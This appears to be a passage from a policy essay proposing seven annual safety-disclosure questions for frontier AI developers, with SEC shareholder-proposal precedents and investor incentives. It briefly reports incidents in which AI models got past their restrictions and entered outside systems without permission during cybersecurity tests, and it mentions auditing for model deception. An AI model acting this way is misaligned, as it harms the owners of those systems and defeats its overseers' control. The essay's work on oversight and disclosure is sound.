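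Preparing for an outside reviewer can also reveal what a company has missed. Anthropic had found the three hacking incidents it reported in July 2026 by scanning about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests. While gathering transcripts for METR in August, it found a set that the first scan had missed and discovered a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious. If a shareholder had asked in July how many incidents there had been, Anthropic could have given an honest but incorrect answer of three.

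## A model AI safety disclosure request and the objections to it

Anthropic undercounted its hacking incidents, so anyone who asks a developer about safety has reason to ask how hard it looked for problems as well as what it found. Investors or campaigners could ask about both by sending a list like the seven questions below to every frontier AI developer on the same day each year.

### Seven questions

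1. Tests. For each model you released or put into broad internal use last year, which tests named in your safety framework did you run, when did you finish each one, and which did you skip or cut short?
2. Incidents. How many times did a model get past its restrictions, enter an outside system without permission or cause serious harm, and how many records did you search to find out?
3. Internal models. What was the longest time a model was in broad internal use before you finished testing it for dangerous capabilities?
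4. Departures. On what dates did you depart from your safety framework or weaken a commitment in it, and who approved each change?
5. Resources. How many full-time staff worked mainly on safety at the end of the year, and what share of your research computing did their work receive in the last quarter?
6. Authority. Who can stop a release, who can overrule them, and how many times last year did they delay, restrict or stop one?
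7. Outside review. Which outside organisations reviewed your safety work, what could they see, who paid them, what could you remove from their reports, and did any review end without publication?

A company could withhold any part of an answer if it gave one of four reasons: the answer would help attackers, it would help competitors, the law forbids publishing it, or the company does not have the figure. The company would also have to name any regulator or reviewer who had seen the answer.

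The last column of this table is a guess at how each question would fare if a filer put it on a ballot by itself and the current federal rule stayed in force.

| Subject | Form of answer | Already public | Possible check | As a shareholder proposal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests | Each test marked finished (with date), cut short or skipped | Many system cards describe the tests a developer ran | Compare with the tests named in the framework | Weak: very detailed |
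| Incidents | Count by type; number of records searched | Some developers' own accounts | Later reviews; accounts from people affected | Fair |
| Internal models | Number of days | Scattered remarks in system cards and survey answers | Dates in later system cards | Fair |
| Departures | Dates and job titles, or "none" | Current and past versions of frameworks | Compare the versions; Illinois audits from 2028 | Strong: concerns the company's own policy |
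| Resources | Number of staff; share of computing to the nearest five points | Almost nothing | Changes from year to year; former staff | Weak: staffing is ordinary business |
| Authority | Job titles and a count | Some frameworks name the people | Board committee charters; announced delays | Fair, if it leaves out the board's reasons |
| Outside review | One line per reviewer | Reviewers' reports; some survey answers | Ask the reviewers | Fair |

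A company's answers about outside review would be the easiest to check, because the reviewer can contradict them. Its answers about resources would be the hardest, because it can report a larger safety team by reclassifying existing staff.

Some of the answers would take little work to produce. In its safety framework, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), OpenAI commits to recording what its internal safety advisory group decides and why, so it should be able to count how often the group recommended a delay. OpenAI also promises in the framework to publish the scope of testing for major deployments, but readers still have to work out which tests are missing.

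The request would need to define internal use. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) defines it by the work a model does, such as writing training code or evaluating other models, whether or not the public can use the same model. This is sensible because a developer could otherwise leave out any model it had since released.

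The paper lists fifteen questions and recommends starting with four. Three of these ask for descriptions of which worrying behaviours the company monitors, what safeguards it has, and broadly how its internal models differ from its public ones. A developer could answer these three at length without disclosing much. The fourth, the only one that calls for a number, asks what proportion of changes to the training process a human expert reviews. According to the paper, answering it should place very little burden on a company. The paper adds that a later version could also track the defects that reviewers found, though such figures might belong in private reports to regulators because they could expose gaps in oversight.

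### Rewriting a vague question

Suppose an investor asks, "How does the company ensure that it tests its models adequately before deployment?" Almost any developer can truthfully reply that it tests rigorously throughout development and continually improves its methods. The investor has let the company decide what "adequately" means and when deployment begins.

It would be better to ask, "On what date did more than 100 employees first have access to this model, and on what date did you finish the dangerous-capability tests in your safety framework? If you will not give the dates, which of the four reasons applies, and who outside the company has seen those dates?"

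If a company answers 3 March and 21 March, its staff used the model for 18 days before testing finished. If it withholds the dates because they would help competitors, but says that California's Office of Emergency Services has them, readers know that an official could check. Whoever asks the following year can compare the new answer with either of these. The threshold of 100 employees is arbitrary, and a company could avoid it by giving access to only 99, but it would have to do so deliberately.

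Developers can evidently publish figures like these. Anthropic has disclosed that it set aside 24 hours to test the alignment of Claude Mythos Preview, a model from earlier in 2026, before using it widely inside the company. Charnock and colleagues cite this as a useful governance disclosure. An obvious follow-up question is whether 24 hours was enough.

### Getting the request onto a ballot

The seven questions total about 200 words, well within the 500-word limit for a shareholder proposal. According to LaMothe (2025), *Staff Legal Bulletin No. 14M*, the SEC staff guidance of February 2025, also allows graphics if filers count the words in them, so a filer could print the questions as a blank form. But a company would very probably call the full list micromanagement.

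Lewis and Foda (2025), in *Beyond the Pendulum*, reviewed how SEC staff applied that guidance in its first season. They work for a group that represents filers and disliked many of the decisions. Staff tended to let companies exclude proposals for a particular policy, such as a commitment by Tesla to a moratorium on minerals from deep-sea mining. Filers had a better chance when they asked "whether and how" a company did something.

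The most useful precedent for AI is a proposal at Linde, an industrial gas company. It asked whether and how Linde's lobbying aligned with its climate goals. Linde had already published information about both, but staff did not accept that it had substantially implemented the request. Most frontier AI developers have a safety framework, so a filer could use the same approach and ask for:

> Shareholders request an annual report, at reasonable cost and omitting proprietary information, on whether and how the company's testing and use of its AI models, including those it uses only internally, align with its own safety framework.

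The filer could then offer the seven questions in the supporting statement as suggestions that the board may ignore. Filers at Columbia Sportswear similarly used their supporting statement to leave the scope of emissions targets to management, and staff kept their proposal on the ballot. But the approach can fail. Staff let Domino's Pizza exclude a request for a plan to meet the company's own climate ambitions, and Lewis and Foda could not tell exactly why.

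Staff also let Tractor Supply, an American retailer, exclude a request for a report on the research its board did before changing its diversity policies. A filer should therefore ask an AI developer to disclose who can stop a release and how often they have done so, but not why the board allowed a particular release.

These decisions are only a rough guide now that SEC staff have stopped reviewing exclusions. In 2024 staff refused to let Paramount exclude a request for a report on its use of AI, finding that the request went beyond ordinary business and did not micromanage the company (SEC (2024)). A company might now disregard that decision. Gunderson Dettmer (2026), a law firm, quotes the SEC chairman as saying that companies can reasonably conclude without a letter from staff that "what was once extraordinary" has become ordinary business. That argument would be awkward for Anthropic to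 make because it has warned investors that AI might threaten humanity's existence.

A proposal with this general wording would let a company choose what to report, as Exxon could in 2018. Filers would still need to send the questionnaire separately, and could cite the size of the vote as a reason for the company to answer it.

### Attackers, competitors and lawyers

Developers can object that their answers would help attackers or competitors. Charnock and colleagues say a developer can usually safely describe the training that shapes a model's behavior, but that details of specific safeguards, such as monitoring systems, could show an attacker what to avoid. They also worry that a company might feel compelled to devote more computing power to internal AI research if it sees a rival doing so.

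The seven questions avoid most of this because they ask for dates, counts and job titles instead of test contents or designs. But a list of skipped tests could still show an attacker which safeguards nobody had checked. A company should be able to delay that answer until it has run the tests, as long as it tells readers that it is delaying an answer. Rounding safety work's share of computing to the nearest five percentage points would hide small shifts. It would also make 3% and 7% both appear as 5%, which is a real loss if the true figures are that low.

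Another objection is that lawyers will turn every answer into boilerplate. They have good reason to, since California can penalise a developer for failing to follow its own published framework, and investors can sue over misleading statements. Questions about the past reduce the risk of a California penalty, because a company that reports two departures from its framework has made no promise about next year. They don't reduce the risk of investor lawsuits, so a cautious lawyer at a listed company may well advise saying nothing rather than giving a precise figure that could turn out to be wrong.

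The best reply is to let companies correct their answers without embarrassment. If the form has a box for the number of records searched, a company can easily explain a revision like Anthropic's. If a company instead states only that it takes safety seriously, the numerical boxes would be empty, and the questioner could record the answer as a refusal.

### Candour and gaming

Companies that look hardest for incidents will tend to report the most. Suppose one developer searches 481 million transcripts and reports four serious incidents, while another searches 10,000 and reports none. A newspaper that printed only the incident counts would make the company that searched less look safer. Charnock and colleagues mention a worse possibility, that pressure to publish could discourage developers from examining their own practices closely, for fear of finding something they have to disclose.

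Printing the search effort beside the count would help readers who look at both numbers, though many won't. Asking all the developers on the same day would mean that no company had to go first. Charnock and colleagues suggest that reviewers could keep findings confidential, which would make companies more willing to cooperate but would prevent the public from seeing the findings. It may be impossible to get companies to cooperate fully if their most embarrassing information will be published in full.

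Investors might not punish candour, but there is no good evidence either way because no developer has yet published a full set of specific answers.

Companies can also use any published list to work out what to optimise. A developer could remove the hard tests from its framework and then run every test that remains, or wait for 99 employees to finish with a model before giving it to the hundredth. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) warn that even audits could become a "checkbox exercise" and want auditors to protect their criteria against gaming.

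A questionnaire's organisers could reduce the temptation to game it by publishing the answers without a score. They could also keep five questions the same each year and change the other two at short notice. The question about departures would reveal that a company had removed hard tests from its framework only if the company admitted that this weakened a commitment. But outsiders cannot detect most gaming from the answers alone. Brundage and colleagues argue that transparency cannot justify trust in frontier developers unless independent experts also see confidential information.

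They propose four levels of assurance. At the lower levels, auditors rely heavily on what the company gives them. At the highest, auditors could rule out serious deception, but the top two levels are not yet technically feasible. They recommend that the most advanced developers aim for the second level soon, with auditors giving the board a full report and the public a redacted one. A shareholder could therefore ask whether the board had received the full report, and the company could answer without revealing its contents.

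### When refusal costs nothing

For its pilot review of four developers in early 2026, METR let each company withdraw silently at any point before approving the use of its confidential information. All four stayed, but if one had left, the public might never have known. METR explains that it depends on good working relationships with the companies. It also held back some unflattering claims that it considered neither solidly defensible nor very relevant. That is an understandable compromise for a reviewer who needs access to a company's offices.

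People who send a questionnaire need no such access, so they can publish every refusal. There are only about nine frontier developers, so each refusal would be much more conspicuous than one of the 29,500 failing grades CDP gave in 2022. Still, this objection is largely right, because an unanswered question hurts a company only if someone with power over it cares, and founders control the votes at several of the most important companies.

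Customers and insurers could supply some of the missing pressure. Brundage and colleagues recommend that governments require audits of the AI systems they buy and require developers to carry explicit insurance for AI risks. A government department or an insurer could also require a developer to answer the seven questions before doing business with it. A developer would find it harder to ignore a customer about to sign a large contract than a foundation with $2,000 of shares.

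### Whether investors want the answers

Investors' interest in AI governance is real but limited. Majority Action (2026), a shareholder advocacy group, counted 18 votes on AI proposals in the 2025 season. Eight proposals won more than 20% of the independent vote, and five of those won more than 30%. Universal Asset Owners' *Meta's AGM and the ceiling of stewardship* (2026) reports about 27% support for the most popular AI proposal at Meta in May 2026. This figure is probably also a share of the independent vote, because AI proposals at Alphabet, Amazon and Meta averaged only 7.6% of all votes that year.

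*The Role of Investors in AI Governance* (2026), from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, draws on six roundtables with 62 institutional investors and 60 interviews. The initiative thinks researchers have paid too little attention to what investors could do. The Oxford Internet Institute's *Shareholder AI activism* proposes to study shareholder pressure as an addition to regulation and ethics principles. But most of the people at the roundtables worked in stewardship, the department that talks to companies and casts votes. Their colleagues who decide which shares to buy might have shown less interest.

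Even investors interested in AI seldom ask about catastrophe. Railpen, which manages over £34 billion for British railway workers' pensions, has written a detailed framework for questioning companies about AI, *Achieving effective AI governance*. It concentrates on short- and medium-term risks because the long-term ones are "virtually unknown", and it acknowledges that few stewardship staff are AI experts. A fund like this might welcome the seven questions because asking them requires little technical knowledge.

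### The universal owner argument

Railpen calls itself a universal owner, meaning an investor with holdings so broad that it cannot escape risks to the whole economy by selling shares in one company. SHARE (2026), a Canadian group that advises investors, distinguishes these systemic risks from risks to a single holding. A universal owner has a financial reason to restrain a company that profits by endangering the owner's other holdings. In 2024, 64 companies were due to face shareholder proposals based on this argument, according to Sustainable Investor's *Systemic Risk on the Ballot*.

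Suppose a pension fund owns 0.5% of an AI developer and 0.5% of every other listed company. Releasing a model three months early, before testing is finished, would add $20 billion to the developer's value but carry a 1% chance of an accident that costs the other companies $5 trillion. The fund would gain $100 million on its shares in the developer. Its share of the losses from an accident would be $25 billion, so its expected loss is $250 million. The fund should therefore want the developer to finish testing first, even though an investor who owns only the developer should want the early release.

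That conclusion depends on the 1% chance of an accident. If the chance is below 0.4%, the fund gains from the early release too. An early release may also benefit other companies. If it made them $40 billion more productive, the fund would favour it unless the chance of an accident exceeded 1.2%. Nobody outside the developer has the information to estimate that chance, and people inside may not either. The universal owner argument therefore supports demanding test results more strongly than demanding delay, because the fund needs the results to know whether it should want a delay.

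*Technology governance shareholder activism* makes the related argument that shareholders should prefer technology with fewer harmful side effects than executives do. At Anthropic the conflict may run the other way, since Amodei has called for the industry to slow down and investors have just paid for rapid growth. SAN's *Going public puts Anthropic’s safety mission under new pressure* warned of this conflict before the listing. Gioino (2026) went further in *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto*, but the founders' voting control prevents other investors from vetoing the mission by vote. Those investors can still sell their shares, and a falling share price makes it harder to raise money and keep staff. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* argues that four of the five things that might have made Anthropic pause have already failed or never had any force.

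Share prices also show little sign of reflecting catastrophic risk. Google's shares fell 9% in one day after its chatbot Bard made a factual error, and Railpen cites the fall as evidence that AI risks can be expensive. But investors were probably worried that Google was falling behind, which would push a company to move faster. Insurers struggle to price even ordinary AI risks because they have so little history to go on. And an investor who fears extinction can't profit from being right, because nobody would be alive to collect on the bet.

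Fund managers have little incentive to spend money on stewardship, even when their clients would benefit. In the example above, waiting saves the pension fund $150 million. A manager who charges 0.05% a year would earn an extra $75,000 from that, which would not pay for one good analyst. Universal Asset Owners cites work by Bebchuk and Hirst on why even very large diversified managers spend too little on stewardship.

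Large investors also disagree about which AI risks are systemic. Norway's wealth fund backed a 2026 proposal at Alphabet on government AI contracts, and a campaigner for it told Fortune (2026) that the fund's support showed "a real concern about systemic risk and human rights violations". The Anti-Defamation League and the investment adviser JLens urged shareholders to reject the proposal, saying it singled out Israel. A request about safety tests would at least avoid that dispute.

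Bondholders may have a better reason than shareholders to want the answers. They receive the same interest however fast a developer moves, so they gain little from an early release but could lose the whole loan in a disaster. Bondholders don't vote at annual meetings, but they can ask questions before they lend, and the companies building AI data centres are borrowing a great deal. J.P. Morgan estimates that AI-linked companies will make up about 14% of its index of US investment-grade bonds in 2026, a larger share than banks.
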